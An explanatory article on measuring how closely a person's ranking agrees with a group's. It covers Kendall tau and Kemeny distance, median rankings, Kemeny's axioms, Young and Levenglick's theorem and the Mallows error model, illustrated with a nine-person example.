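# How closely one person's ranking agrees with a group's: distance to the Kemeny ranking and other median rankings

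## Rankings, pairwise disagreements and the median ranking

When the members of a group each rank the same options, someone may want a single ranking for the whole group and to know which member comes closest to it. Social choice theory, the study of how individual preferences combine into collective ones, has a method for both that only requires counting pairs. Two rankings disagree on a pair of options if they put the two in opposite orders. The Kemeny ranking, named after the mathematician John Kemeny, is the one with the fewest total disagreements with the members' rankings. A member's distance from the group is the number of pairs on which their ranking disagrees with the Kemeny ranking.

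Suppose nine people rank four options, A, B, C and D, and can send only one of the nine to the meeting where the options will be decided. Two people rank them ABCD (A best, D worst), two BACD, two ABDC, two BADC, and one ACBD. Whose ranking best represents the group's? Counting first places doesn't answer this, because the five people who put A first hold three different rankings.

The same question comes up in the design of voting rules. Finding the collective choice with the least total distance to all voters takes too much computation, so *Binary Aggregation by Selection of the Most Representative Voters* (Endriss and Grandi, 2014) studies rules that adopt the most representative voter's choices as the group's. The voters answer yes or no on a list of related issues. A ranking can also be written this way, as answers to questions like "is A above B?", one for each pair.

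### Counting disagreements between two rankings

A ranking here orders m options from best to worst, without ties unless stated otherwise. The profile is the list of the n members' rankings, including repeats, so the nine-person profile has nine entries but only five different rankings. There are m(m-1)/2 pairs among m options, so four options make six pairs.

The Kendall tau distance d between two rankings is the number of pairs of options that they order oppositely. BACD and ABCD disagree only about A and B, so d = 1. BADC and ABCD disagree about A and B and also about C and D, so d = 2. ABCD and its reverse, DCBA, disagree about all six pairs, so d = 6, the maximum for four options.

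*Diversity, Agreement, and Polarization in Elections* (2023) instead defines the distance as the smallest number of swaps of neighbouring options that turns one ranking into the other. For example, turning ACBD into BADC takes three swaps, passing through ABCD and BACD. This definition always gives the same number as counting the pairs that the two rankings order differently. Each swap of neighbours changes the order of only one pair, so there must be at least as many swaps as reversed pairs. That many swaps is also enough, because as long as the rankings differ, some pair of neighbours in the first is in the opposite order in the second, and swapping them removes one disagreement.

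Because so many fields compare ordered lists, the measure goes by many names. Can and Storcken (2013), in *A re-characterization of the Kemeny distance*, list swap distance, bubble-sort distance and inversion metric among others, and trace its use back as far as Cramer in 1750. The usual name comes from the statistician Maurice Kendall, who turned the count into a correlation coefficient in *A new measure of rank correlation* (1938). To get Kendall's tau, score each pair +1 if the two rankings order it the same way and -1 if they order it oppositely, then take the average. BACD and ABCD agree on five pairs and disagree on one, so tau = (5 - 1)/6, or 0.67. In terms of the distance,

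tau = 1 - 4d/(m(m-1)),

which runs from +1 for identical rankings to -1 for reversed ones. The rescaling matters when the number of options varies. A distance of 3 means a tau of 0 on four options, where it is half the maximum, and a tau of 0.87 on ten options, where it is 3 pairs out of 45.

The Kemeny distance extends the count of reversed pairs to rankings with ties. A reversed pair counts 1, and a pair tied in only one of the two rankings counts 1/2. Kemeny's own scale doubles both figures, and much of the later literature does the same, so swapping two neighbours counts as 2 in Can and Storcken's formula. Totals published on the doubled scale need to be halved before they can be compared with a plain count of reversed pairs.

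### The median of the nine-person profile

With nine rankings instead of two, we can count how many members prefer each item in a pair. The pair's margin is the larger count minus the smaller.

| Pair | Members for and against | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 5–4 | 1 |
| C over D | 5–4 | 1 |
| B over C | 8–1 | 7 |
| A over C | 9–0 | 9 |
| A over D | 9–0 | 9 |
| B over D | 9–0 | 9 |

The majority relation records, for each pair, the option that more members prefer. In this profile, the six pairwise majorities are all consistent with one ranking, ABCD.

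A Kemeny ranking, or median ranking, is a ranking whose total Kendall tau distance to the members is as small as possible, and that smallest total is the Kemeny score. Four options have only 24 rankings, so a patient person could add up the nine distances for each of them. An identity that Madarasi (2026), in *The Complexity of Kemeny Aggregation with Three Rankings*, proves in a few lines makes this unnecessary. Whatever ranking the group adopts, each pair costs at least the number of members on its smaller side, because those members disagree if the ranking follows the majority. If the ranking goes against the majority, the cost of the pair rises to the larger side, and the increase is exactly the margin. So the total distance of any ranking is

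(the sum of the smaller sides over all pairs) + (the margins of the pairs on which the ranking goes against the majority).

For the nine people the first term is 4 + 4 + 1 = 9, and no ranking can have a lower total. ABCD goes against no majority, so its total is 9. Every other ranking reverses at least one pair, which raises its total. BACD reverses A and B, ABDC reverses C and D, and each totals 10. DCBA reverses every pair and totals 45. ABCD is therefore the Kemeny ranking, with a Kemeny score of 9. It is the only one for this profile, though some other profiles have several.

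The word "median" comes from an analogy with numbers. The median of 1, 2 and 9 is 2, which is also the number with the smallest total gap to the three: 1 + 0 + 7 = 8, against 3 + 2 + 5 = 10 for the mean, 4. *Is the preference of the majority representative?* (Bhattacharya and Gravel, 2021) extends this property to preferences. Statisticians justify the median as a summary because it minimises the sum of absolute differences, and the mean because it minimises the sum of squared ones, so a collective preference might count as representative if it minimises the sum of distances to the members' preferences. Bhattacharya and Gravel prove that the majority relation does this among all possible relations, including those that are not rankings. As in Madarasi's identity, each pair adds to the total independently of the others, and siding with the majority keeps each pair's contribution as small as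 possible.

Their result covers the Kemeny distance and every other distance that adds up a positive weight for each point of difference. It fails for distances built in other ways, such as those that compare the positions of options. It also assumes that the aim is to minimise the sum of distances, so it doesn't support the majority's view for someone who would rather minimise the sum of squared distances, as the mean does.

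Amodio, D'Ambrosio and Siciliano (2014), in *Accurate algorithms for identifying the median ranking*, start their history with Borda, who in 1781 proposed adding up the positions that voters give each option and ordering the options by their totals. (On the nine-person profile, A gets 13, B 15, C 30 and D 32, so Borda's method also gives ABCD.) Condorcet criticised this method and proposed deciding each pair by majority. Kendall introduced his coefficient in 1938. In *Mathematics without Numbers* (1959), Kemeny set out conditions that a distance between rankings should meet, and in a 1962 book he and J. Laurie Snell published the proof that only one distance meets them. Amodio and colleagues credit Kemeny and Snell with proposing to use that distance to define a median ranking.

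### When majorities run in a circle

Condorcet found that majority preferences can form a cycle, which leaves a gap in his method. For example, if three people hold the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB, two prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A.

This is a Condorcet cycle. Each person's ranking has a consistent order, but the majority relation does not, because following it from A to B to C leads back to A. In *Cycles and Social Choice*, Schwartz shows that whichever of the three options the group settles on, some voters have the power to reject it in favour of one they like more. Bhattacharya and Gravel proved that the majority relation still minimises total distance, which is 3 in this case (one dissenter for each pair). But scoring members by their closeness to the group runs into a more basic problem, because the majority relation is no longer a ranking and has no top or bottom.

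The Kemeny ranking avoids this problem by considering only rankings. Any ranking of the three options must go against at least one of the three majorities, each with a margin of 1, so the lowest possible total is 3 + 1 = 4 disagreements. ABC reaches this total by going against the majority for C over A. BCA and CAB also reach it, by going against the majorities for A over B and B over C respectively, so this group has three equally good medians.

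A cycle requires at least one thin majority. If the majorities among three options form a cycle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, no single ranking can agree with all three, since a ranking that puts A above B and B above C must also put A above C. Each member therefore supports at most two of the three majorities, and at least one majority has the support of no more than two thirds of the group. The same is true of longer cycles, because when every pair has a majority winner, the options in a longer cycle always include three that form a cycle. Madarasi uses the classical result that if every pairwise majority has the support of more than two thirds of the members, the majorities form a ranking, and that ranking is the only median. This condition is sufficient but far from necessary. The nine-person group has no cycle, although two of its majorities are 5–4, the narrowest possible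 with nine voters.

### How far each of the nine stands from the median

With ABCD as the median, each member's score takes a moment to work out.

| Ranking | Members | Pairs ordered against ABCD | Distance to the median | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABCD | 2 | none | 0 | 1 |
| BACD | 2 | A and B | 1 | 0.67 |
| ABDC | 2 | C and D | 1 | 0.67 |
| ACBD | 1 | B and C | 1 | 0.67 |
| BADC | 2 | A and B, C and D | 2 | 0.33 |

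The nine distances add up to 9, which is the Kemeny score by definition. Because tau is a rescaling of the distance, the median is also the ranking with the highest average tau with the members, here 0.67. By this measure, the group should send one of the two people who hold ABCD, and the members who hold BADC are the least typical.

Five people are at distance 1 from the median ranking. Four of them took the smaller side of a 5–4 split on one pair, while the person who ranked ACBD disagreed with all eight others on one pair. The distance doesn't reflect this difference, because it compares each person's ranking only with the median and ignores how many people agree with each of the median's pairwise preferences.

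### What chance alone produces

A tau of 0.67 looks like substantial agreement. On four options it is easy to reach by luck.

A ranking of m options drawn at random is as likely to reverse each pair as to match it, so on average it reverses half of the pairs and lies m(m-1)/4 from any fixed ranking. For four options the average distance is 3, which corresponds to a tau of 0. The full distribution of distances matters more than the average. Kendall's 1938 paper gave this distribution for tau by comparing one ranking with all possible rankings, so that readers could judge whether a value was significant.

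With four options, the rankings at each distance from ABCD can be counted by hand. Any ranking of them can be built by inserting A, B, C and D in that order. B can go after A, which reverses no pairs, or before it, which reverses one. C can then reverse 0, 1 or 2 pairs, and D can reverse 0, 1, 2 or 3. These choices give 2 × 3 × 4 = 24 rankings, and each ranking's distance from ABCD is the total number of pairs reversed. Three rankings are at distance 1. *Triangle of Mahonian numbers T(n,k)*, in the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS), lists the counts for every distance, and Shreevatsa R (2009) contributed the running totals to the same encyclopedia.

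| Distance from a fixed ranking | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kendall's tau | 1 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0 | -0.33 | -0.67 | -1 |
| Rankings at that distance | 1 | 3 | 5 | 6 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Rankings at that distance or nearer | 1 | 4 | 9 | 15 | 20 | 23 | 24 |

Four of the 24 possible rankings of four options lie within distance 1 of any given ranking. Someone who ordered the options at random would have one chance in six of a tau of 0.67 or better, and three chances in eight of at least 0.33. A high tau by chance is even more likely for the best of several people. If nine people all ranked at random, the chance that at least one of them landed within distance 1 of a ranking fixed beforehand would be 1 - (5/6)^9, about 81%. So a tau of 0.67 on four options is weak evidence about the person who has it.

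The same tau is much harder to get by chance when there are more options. With nine options, a tau of 0.67 means that 6 of the 36 pairs are reversed, and by the encyclopedia's counts only 2,298 of the 362,880 possible rankings do that well, about one in 158. For longer lists, the normal curve can replace exact counts, because Kendall found that the distribution of distances quickly approaches it as options are added. With m options, the mean distance is m(m-1)/4 and the variance is m(m-1)(2m+5)/72. For nine options, the mean is 18 and the standard deviation is about 4.8, so a distance of 6 is two and a half standard deviations below the mean.

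This baseline suits an outsider whose ranking didn't help determine the median. A member's ranking did, and in a small group its influence can be large. If one of the two people who ranked ABCD is removed from the nine-person profile, A against B is tied 4–4, and so is C against D, so the other eight rankings don't favour ABCD over BADC. The removed person's perfect score therefore came partly from their own vote. A fairer test would leave each person out in turn, find the median of the remaining rankings, and measure the person's distance to it.

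## Why disagreement is counted pair by pair: Kemeny's axioms

Counting reversed pairs is only one way to compare two rankings. ABCD and BADC differ on two pairs, but each of the four options moves one place, so a measure that adds up the places moved would give 4. A cruder measure would give 1 to any two rankings that differ. Kemeny argued for the pair count indirectly, by setting conditions for any distance between rankings, with ties allowed. Only the pair count meets all of them, so anyone who prefers another distance has to reject at least one.

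The table uses Can and Storcken's names for the conditions. R, S and T stand for rankings of the same options.

| Condition | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Metric | Distances are never negative, are zero only between identical rankings, are the same in both directions, and never get shorter by a detour | d(R,S) ≥ 0; d(R,S) = 0 only if R = S; d(R,S) = d(S,R); d(R,T) ≤ d(R,S) + d(S,T) |
| Betweenness | Distances add up exactly when one ranking lies between the other two | d(R,T) = d(R,S) + d(S,T) if and only if S is between R and T |
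| Neutrality | Renaming the options in the same way in both rankings changes nothing | d(πR,πS) = d(R,S) for every renaming π |
| Reducibility | Options that both rankings place identically at the top or bottom make no difference | d(R,S) = d(R′,S′), where R′ and S′ leave those options out |
| Normalization | The smallest positive distance is a fixed unit | the minimum of d(R,S) over R ≠ S is 1 |

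The unit of distance is a convention. Kemeny set the smallest possible difference, a pair that one ranking ties and the other orders, to 1 instead of 1/2, which doubles every distance.

### Which rankings lie between two others

Betweenness needs a careful definition because ties complicate it. Mirkin and Fenner (2016), in *Tied rankings, ordered partitions, and weak orders*, set it out case by case. S lies between R and T if the following holds for every pair of options:

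- If R and T order the pair the same way, or both tie it, S does the same.
- If one of them orders the pair and the other ties it, S does one or the other.
- If R and T order the pair oppositely, S can have either order or a tie.

ABCD and BADC disagree only on the order of A and B and the order of C and D. A ranking between them can put each of those pairs in either order or tie it, but it must keep A and B above C and D. That allows 3 × 3 = 9 rankings, including ABCD and BADC themselves. One of the nine is (AB)CD, where the brackets mark a tie. Apart from ABCD and BADC, only BACD and ABDC have no ties, and each is the ranking of at least one member of the nine-person group.

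ACBD is not between ABCD and BADC, because it puts C above B and they both put B above C. So the betweenness condition requires that

d(ABCD, BADC) = d(ABCD, BACD) + d(BACD, BADC),

and that going through ABDC gives the same total, while going through ACBD gives a larger one.

Two rankings that are exact reverses agree on no pair, so every ranking of the same options lies between them.

### Why the conditions force the count

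The proof is easiest to follow for rankings without ties. Take three options and turn ABC into CBA by swapping neighbours. This takes at least three swaps, and there are two ways to do it in three:

ABC → BAC → BCA → CBA

ABC → ACB → CAB → CBA

On both routes from ABC to CBA, each ranking lies between those before it and those after it, so the betweenness axiom requires the distances of the three steps to add up to d(ABC, CBA).

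Renaming the options can turn any swap of the top two into any other, so by neutrality all these swaps have the same length, t. Likewise, all swaps of the bottom two have the same length, b. The route through BAC swaps the top two, then the bottom two, then the top two again, so its length is 2t + b. The route through ACB swaps the bottom two, then the top two, then the bottom two again, so its length is t + 2b. Both lengths equal the distance from ABC to CBA, so 2t + b = t + 2b, which gives t = b.

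With more options, the same argument applies to any three neighbouring places while everything above and below them stays fixed. Swapping the options in places 1 and 2 moves a ranking the same distance as swapping those in places 2 and 3, which is the same distance as for places 3 and 4, and so on. Every swap of neighbours therefore moves a ranking the same distance, c.

The shortest series of adjacent swaps that turns one ranking into another swaps each pair they disagree on once and never swaps any other pair. Every ranking along the way therefore lies between the two, so the distances for the individual swaps add up. Each swap adds c, so the distance between two rankings is c times the number of pairs they order differently. For example, ACBD and BADC order three pairs differently, so the distance between them is 3c. Setting c to 1 gives the Kendall tau distance.

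This proves that no other distance can meet the conditions. The pair count does meet them, and only betweenness needs checking. If S lies between R and T, each pair that R and T order oppositely is reversed exactly once, either from R to S or from S to T, so those two distances add up to the distance from R to T. If S does not lie between them, S differs from both on some pair that R and T order the same way. That pair counts toward both the distance from R to S and the distance from S to T, but not toward the distance from R to T, so the two distances add up to more than the direct one.

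### Ties and the score matrix

A tie counts as half a disagreement because of betweenness and neutrality. Cook, Kress and Seiford (1986) show this with two options in *An axiomatic approach to distance on partial orderings*. A tie between A and B lies between "A above B" and "B above A", so by betweenness its distances from the two orders add up to the distance between them. Exchanging the names A and B turns one order into the other and leaves the tie unchanged, so by neutrality the tie is equally far from both. Each distance is therefore half the distance between the two orders.

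Cook and colleagues also cover partial orderings, in which a person can leave two options uncompared. The conditions so far don't settle how far an uncompared pair is from a tie, so Cook and colleagues add an axiom that makes it as far from a tie as from either order. Each of these distances comes to 1/2.

For longer rankings, Can and Storcken break the ties in both directions. Suppose one person's ranking is ABC and another's is C(AB), with C first and A and B tied. Breaking the tie to agree with ABC gives CAB, and breaking it the other way gives CBA. The rankings ABC, CAB, C(AB) and CBA lie on a line in that order, with C(AB) halfway between CAB and CBA. CAB is at distance 2 from ABC and CBA is at distance 3, so C(AB) is at the average, 2.5. If both rankings have ties, Can and Storcken extend the line beyond each of them to a ranking without ties, then subtract the two end pieces from the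 total.

A single formula covers all of these cases. Kendall had represented a ranking by a table of scores, now called its score matrix. The score a(i,j) is 1 if option i is above option j, -1 if it is below, and 0 if the two are tied or are the same option. If b(i,j) are the scores of another ranking, the distance between the two is

d = 1/4 × the sum of |a(i,j) - b(i,j)| over all i and j.

Each pair of options appears twice in the sum, once as (i,j) and once as (j,i). A reversed pair has a gap of 2 both times, so it adds 4 to the sum and, multiplied by 1/4, adds 1 to the distance. A pair tied in only one ranking has a gap of 1 both times, so it adds 2 to the sum and 1/2 to the distance. Amodio and colleagues use 1/2 in place of 1/4 because they follow Kemeny and Snell's scale, which doubles these distances.

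| | A,B | B,A | A,C | C,A | B,C | C,B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score in ABC | 1 | -1 | 1 | -1 | 1 | -1 |
| Score in C(AB) | 0 | 0 | -1 | 1 | -1 | 1 |
| Gap | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The gaps add up to 10, and a quarter of that is 2.5, as before.

An even simpler way to get the same number is to write each ranking as a set of ordered pairs, with xy in the set when x is at least as high as y. Two options contribute one pair if they are not tied and two if they are. Every ranking also contains the pair of each option with itself, so these can be left out. ABC then becomes {AB, AC, BC}, and C(AB) becomes {CA, CB, AB, BA}. Five pairs appear in only one of these sets: AC, BC, CA, CB and BA. They form the symmetric difference of the two sets, and half their number is again 2.5.

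Mirkin and Fenner prove that the size of the symmetric difference always equals the Kemeny distance on the doubled scale. They call this rather counter-intuitive, because each entry in the score matrix has three possible values, while set membership has only two. The two measures are equal because a reversed pair gives each set one entry that the other lacks, while a pair tied in only one ranking gives that ranking's set one extra entry.

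Betweenness is also simpler in terms of sets. S lies between R and T if it contains every entry that both contain and no entry that both lack. Additivity then follows without any swaps, because for each entry that belongs to only one of R and T, S differs from exactly one of the two.

A ranking that ties all the options differs from any tie-free ranking by 1/2 on each pair. Four options form six pairs, so the tied ranking is at distance 3 from all 24 tie-free rankings. If the group's ranking has no ties, a person who refused to distinguish among the options would get the same score as people who ordered them at random would get on average.

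### The redundant condition

Neither the argument for rankings without ties nor its extension to ties used reducibility, though the condition appears in almost every lemma of Kemeny and Snell's proof. In *A Novel Distance-Based Approach to Constrained Rank Aggregation*, Farnoud, Milenkovic and Touri (2012) proved that reducibility is redundant for rankings without ties and conjectured that the same holds with ties. Can and Storcken proved this conjecture in 2013 by showing that the metric, betweenness, neutrality and normalization conditions determine the Kemeny distance, and so imply reducibility. Cook and colleagues had already used a much weaker version of reducibility in 1986. It applies only when two rankings differ on a single pair, and makes the distance between them the same as if those two options were the only ones.

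Dropping reducibility would not allow the top of a ranking to count for more than the bottom, because the two-route argument rules this out. Reducibility looks like the condition that makes them count equally. For example, it makes reversing a block of three options add the same distance at the end of a list of six as in places 2 to 4.

None of the remaining four conditions is redundant. Can and Storcken show this by finding, for each one, a function that breaks it and meets the other three:

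- Counting every pair that involves one favoured option double breaks neutrality.
- Giving 1 to any two different rankings breaks betweenness.
- Multiplying the Kemeny distance by 2 breaks normalization.
- Changing the values for one particular set of two options, so that the distance from a tie to an order differs from the distance back, breaks the metric condition.

In the published abstract, Can and Storcken conclude that the Kemeny distance is "much less demanding than it seems". The shorter list does have fewer conditions to accept, but it admits exactly the same distance as the longer one, so anyone who accepts it is also committed to reducibility.

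### How much additivity alone decides

Most of the theorem's force comes from one condition. Aveni, Crippa and Principi (2024), in *On the Weighted Top-Difference Distance*, worked out what additivity over betweenness implies by itself, without neutrality, for rankings without ties. They proved that a distance has this property exactly when each pair of options has a fixed weight w(x,y) and

d(R,S) = the sum of w(x,y) over the pairs that R and S order oppositely.

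So additivity already dictates a sum over reversed pairs. Neutrality then makes the weights equal, and normalization sets their common value.

It is not obvious why a pair's weight can't depend on where the pair stands in the ranking. Three options are enough to see the reason. Their six rankings form a ring in which neighbours are one swap apart: ABC, BAC, BCA, CBA, CAB, ACB, and back to ABC. Call the costs of the six steps s1 to s6. ABC and CBA are reverses of each other, so both ways round the ring between them must cost the same:

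s1 + s2 + s3 = s4 + s5 + s6.

BAC and CAB are also reverses, so

s2 + s3 + s4 = s5 + s6 + s1.

Subtracting one equation from the other gives s1 - s4 = s4 - s1, so s1 = s4. The step from ABC to BAC swaps A and B when both rank above C, and the step from CBA to CAB swaps them when both rank below C. The two steps must therefore cover the same distance, even though nothing so far requires the distance to treat all options alike.

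Additivity also excludes any distance on which further disagreements add less than earlier ones. For example, suppose the distance between any two different rankings is 1. Then ABCD to BACD is 1 and BACD to BADC is 1, but ABCD to BADC is also 1, when additivity requires 2. The square root of the pair count fails in the same way, since it gives 1 for each of the two steps but 1.41 for the full distance.

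This is restrictive, because a single difference of opinion can reverse several pairs. Suppose A is a better but more expensive version of B, and C is a better but more expensive version of D. Someone who ranks them ABCD might rank them BADC if they cared more about price. Counting pairs scores this one difference in taste as two disagreements, the same as two unrelated changes of mind.

In return, additivity makes medians easier to find, which is why we could read the nine-person group's median off the margins. Bhattacharya and Gravel's argument for siding with the majority on each pair also depends on it.

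Other axioms can lead to a different distance. *Priority Ranking and Consensus Formation* (1978) gives one such set and proves that only one distance satisfies it. Finding the median of complete rankings under that distance is an assignment problem, which means matching options to places so that the total distance to the group's rankings is as small as possible. Uniqueness is therefore a reason to use the Kemeny distance only for someone who finds Kemeny's axioms more convincing than the alternatives.

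### Reasons to reject the conditions

Farnoud and colleagues use the Economist Intelligence Unit's list of the ten best cities to live in, which ranks Melbourne first, Vienna second, Toronto fourth and Calgary fifth. Swapping Melbourne and Vienna changes which city is ranked best in the world, but readers may take some time to notice a swap of Toronto and Calgary. The pair count is 1 for either swap. Farnoud and colleagues also cite data on Google searches, where the difference in clicks between the first and second results is much larger than the differences further down the page.

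Nishimura and Ok (2022), in *A class of dissimilarity semimetrics for preference relations*, make a similar objection in terms of choices. Economists care about preferences mostly because they affect what people choose from a menu, meaning a set of two or more available options. With five options, swapping the top two in a person's ranking changes their choice in eight menus, but swapping the bottom two changes it in only one.

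The same problem arises in the nine-person group. BACD and ABDC are both at distance 1 from the median, ABCD. But someone who holds BACD would choose differently from someone who holds ABCD in all four menus that contain both A and B, including the full set of options. Someone who holds ABDC would do so only if C and D were the only options. If the group's delegate has to pick one option at the meeting, this difference matters most, but the distances don't reflect it.

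Nishimura and Ok also criticize how Kemeny's distance treats ties. ADCB and the ranking that ties all four options are both at distance 3 from ABCD. A person who ranks the options ADCB still chooses A whenever it is available, and their choices differ from ABCD's on four of the eleven possible menus. A person who is indifferent among all four options would accept anything on any menu, so their choices differ from ABCD's on all eleven.

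These examples cast doubt on betweenness, because neutrality concerns the options' names, not their positions. BAC counts as between ABC and CBA, but given all three options, someone who holds BAC would choose B, while the people at either end would choose A and C. Nishimura and Ok keep additivity but apply it in fewer cases by defining betweenness more strictly. Farnoud and colleagues keep the usual definition but require only that, when two rankings differ on more than one pair, distances add up through at least one ranking between them, rather than through all of them. Both changes allow distances that give more weight to the top of the ranking.

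Neutrality is open to a separate objection. Toronto and Calgary are both in Canada, so swapping them is a smaller disagreement about where life is good than swapping Melbourne and Vienna, which are on different continents. Someone who wants swaps of similar options to count for less can drop neutrality and keep additivity. By Aveni and colleagues' theorem, the distance is still a sum over reversed pairs, with a smaller weight for Toronto and Calgary.

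## Closeness to the Kemeny ranking as the measure of representativeness

Kemeny's axioms determine the distance between two rankings, but not which ranking to measure a group's members against. Kemeny proposed two candidates, the median and the mean, which minimizes the sum of squared distances to the members' rankings, but he never chose between them. Young and Levenglick (1977), in *A Consistent Extension of Condorcet's Election Principle*, argued for the median because the mean can overrule a majority.

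Suppose three people hold the ranking ABC and two hold BCA. ABC is at distance 0 from three people and 2 from the other two, so its distances total 4 and their squares total 8. BAC is at distance 1 from everyone, so both totals are 5. No ranking has a smaller total distance than ABC or a smaller total squared distance than BAC, so the median is ABC and the mean is BAC. The mean puts B first, although three of the five people rank A first.

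### The only rule that meets three conditions

Young and Levenglick consider every possible rule that takes a group's rankings and returns one or more winning rankings. They ask for three things:

- Neutrality: renaming the options in every member's ranking renames them in the result and changes nothing else.
- Consistency: if two separate groups have at least one winning ranking in common, the winning rankings of the merged group are exactly the ones they have in common.
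- The Condorcet condition: if more members prefer A to B than B to A, no winning ranking puts B directly above A. If A and B are tied, swapping them in a winning ranking where they are neighbours gives another winning ranking.

Kemeny's rule, which returns all the median rankings, is the only rule that meets all three.

Kemeny's rule meets these three conditions. Distances don't depend on the options' names. A ranking's total distance to a merged group is the sum of its totals for the two parts, so if any rankings are best for both parts, they are exactly the rankings that are best for the whole. And if a ranking puts B directly above A although a majority prefers A to B, swapping the two changes no other pair and lowers the total by the margin, so that ranking was not a median.

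The harder part is proving that no other rule works. The first step is to show that any two groups with the same margin on every pair must get the same result. Take a third group with the opposite margins, for example by turning every ranking in the first group upside down. Merging it with either of the other two groups ties every pair. The Condorcet condition then allows any swap of neighbours in a winning ranking, so every ranking wins. Now merge all three groups. By consistency, the result is the same as the first group's, because the second and third groups together are fully tied. It is also the same as the second group's, because the first and third groups together are fully tied. The first two groups therefore get the same result. Young and Levenglick did not have to assume that all members count equally, because it follows from this step.

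Consistency also settles what to do about cycles. Suppose that seven people rank three options, and that three hold ABC, two hold BCA and two hold CAB. A beats B by 5–2, B beats C by 5–2, and C beats A by 4–3. The Condorcet condition rules out any ranking with B directly above A, C directly above B, or A directly above C. That still leaves ABC, BCA and CAB. To decide among them, split the seven into two groups:

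- One person with each of the three rankings. The same three candidates remain, and by neutrality all three win, because renaming the options in a circle leaves the group as it was.
- Two people with ABC, one with BCA and one with CAB. Here A beats B and B beats C by 3–1, and A and C are tied. BCA can't win, since swapping the tied C and A would make BAC win too, and BAC puts B directly above A. CAB fails in the same way, so only ABC wins.

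The only ranking that wins in both groups is ABC, so ABC must win for all seven. ABC is also the median, because it goes against one majority with a margin of 1, while BCA and CAB each go against a majority with a margin of 3.

Young and Levenglick's proof uses only a small part of the Condorcet condition. If an option ties with every other option, swapping it with any neighbour in a winning ranking must give another winning ranking. Together with neutrality and consistency, this leaves three rules: Kemeny's, the rule that reverses Kemeny's rankings, and the rule that always returns every ranking. For a group of one, only Kemeny's rule returns just that person's ranking.

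This is where Kemeny's rule differs from Borda's method, which ranks options by their total positions and also meets both neutrality and consistency. Suppose one person holds ABC and another BCA. A is tied with B and with C, and both people prefer B to C. Kemeny's rule returns ABC, BAC and BCA, because the pairwise votes don't favor any particular place for A. Borda's method returns only BAC, because A's first and last places average out to the middle. Someone who thinks that ranking A first and C last shows a stronger preference for A over C than ranking them next to each other has a reason to side with Borda.

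Lederer (2024), in *Bivariate Scoring Rules*, describes a family of rules that contains both Kemeny's rule and Borda's method. Each member gives points to every pair of options, and the number can depend on the two options' positions in that member's ranking. Kemeny's rule gives every pair the same number, and Borda's method gives more to pairs that are further apart. Lederer proves that Kemeny's rule is the only one in the family for which the group's ranking of some options depends only on how the members order those options.

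One of Lederer's examples shows how the others can break this condition. It adds a fourth option, D, to the rankings of the seven people above, so that three now hold ABCD, two hold BCDA and two hold CDAB. Each person's order of A, B and C is unchanged. Without D, Borda's method scores A, B and C at 8, 7 and 6 points. With D, it scores them at 11, 12 and 13, so their order reverses. Kemeny's ranking of the three is still ABC. Anyone who wants the top of a ranking to count for more, as some critics of Kemeny's distance do, has to accept this kind of dependence on an added option if they use a rule from Lederer's family.

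Lederer also warns that later writers often misstate Young and Levenglick's theorem. They replace the Condorcet condition with a weaker one, which only requires an option that beats every other by majority to come first. The original condition applies to every pair of neighbours in the ranking, however far down they are.

The theorem is about whole rankings. Young and Levenglick prove that no rule that only names winners can be consistent and also choose exactly the unbeaten options whenever there are any. Take the cycle ABC, BCA, CAB, and suppose that a rule names A among the winners. (The argument is the same for B or C.) Add seven people, four with ACB and three with CAB. Among the seven, A beats C by 4–3 and B by 7–0, so the rule must name A alone. Consistency then requires A alone for all ten people. But among the ten, A and C tie 5–5 and both beat B, so the rule must name both. Young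 and Levenglick's case for the median therefore supports comparing people's whole rankings with the group's, but not comparing only their first choices.

Consistency means that if someone's ranking is a median for each of two departments, it is also a median for the merged organisation. The theorem doesn't cover someone whose ranking is only close to a median of each, since the departments may have no median in common.

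### Distance as error

The theorem identifies a ranking for the group but gives no interpretation of a member's distance from it. Statistics offers one when the options have a correct order and each member tries to find it but makes mistakes.

The Mallows model, named after the statistician Colin Mallows, gives the probability that a member arrives at the ranking R when the true ranking is T:

P(R) = q^d(R,T) / Z

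Here q is a number between 0 and 1, and Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Each additional reversed pair multiplies the probability by q, so the probability falls exponentially with distance. If q is close to 0, almost everyone finds the true ranking, and if q is 1, every ranking is equally likely.

The same formula comes from a simple model of how people judge pairs. Suppose a member compares each pair separately, gets each comparison right with probability p, and starts again if the answers form a cycle. A ranking with one more mistake is then (1 - p)/p times as probable, so q = (1 - p)/p.

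If the members judge independently, the probability of all n rankings together is the product of their probabilities:

q^(total distance from T to the members) / Z^n

Z doesn't depend on T, because the number of rankings at each distance is the same from every starting point. For four options, Z = 1 + 3q + 5q² + 6q³ + 5q⁴ + 3q⁵ + q⁶ whichever ranking is true. Since q is less than 1, the observed rankings are most probable if the true ranking is the one with the smallest total distance to them. The Kemeny ranking is therefore the maximum-likelihood estimate of the true ranking. Le Caillec, van Elst and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized Ranking Aggregation via Gossip*, describe this result as the point where the probabilistic and metric approaches coincide. On this view, a person's distance to the median estimates how many pairs they got wrong.

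The estimate can be unreliable. In the nine-person example, the members' average distance to ABCD is 1, and the best-fitting value of q is about 0.31, so members judge about three pairs in four correctly. BACD and ABDC each have a total distance of 10 instead of 9, so the nine rankings are 0.31 times as probable if either one is the true ranking as they are if ABCD is. If all 24 rankings were equally likely to begin with, ABCD has a probability of about 58% given the nine rankings, which leaves about a 42% chance that the median is not the true ranking. BACD and ABDC have 18% each, and BADC has 6%.

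Averaging each person's distance over these possibilities gives their expected number of errors.

| Ranking | Distance to the median | Expected errors |
|---|---|---|
| ABCD | 0 | 0.47 |
| BACD | 1 | 1.00 |
| ABDC | 1 | 1.00 |
| ACBD | 1 | 1.47 |
| BADC | 2 | 1.53 |

The person who holds ACBD is as far from the median as those who hold BACD, but has almost as many expected errors as those who hold BADC. The group is nearly certain that B is better than C and quite unsure whether A is better than B, so disagreeing with the group about B and C is stronger evidence of a mistake than disagreeing about A and B. Even if the model is right, distance to the median discards some of the information in the rankings about each person's accuracy.

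The distances also tend to understate how far the members are, on average, from the true ranking. The median has the smallest possible total distance to the members, so their average distance to it cannot exceed their average distance to the true ranking.

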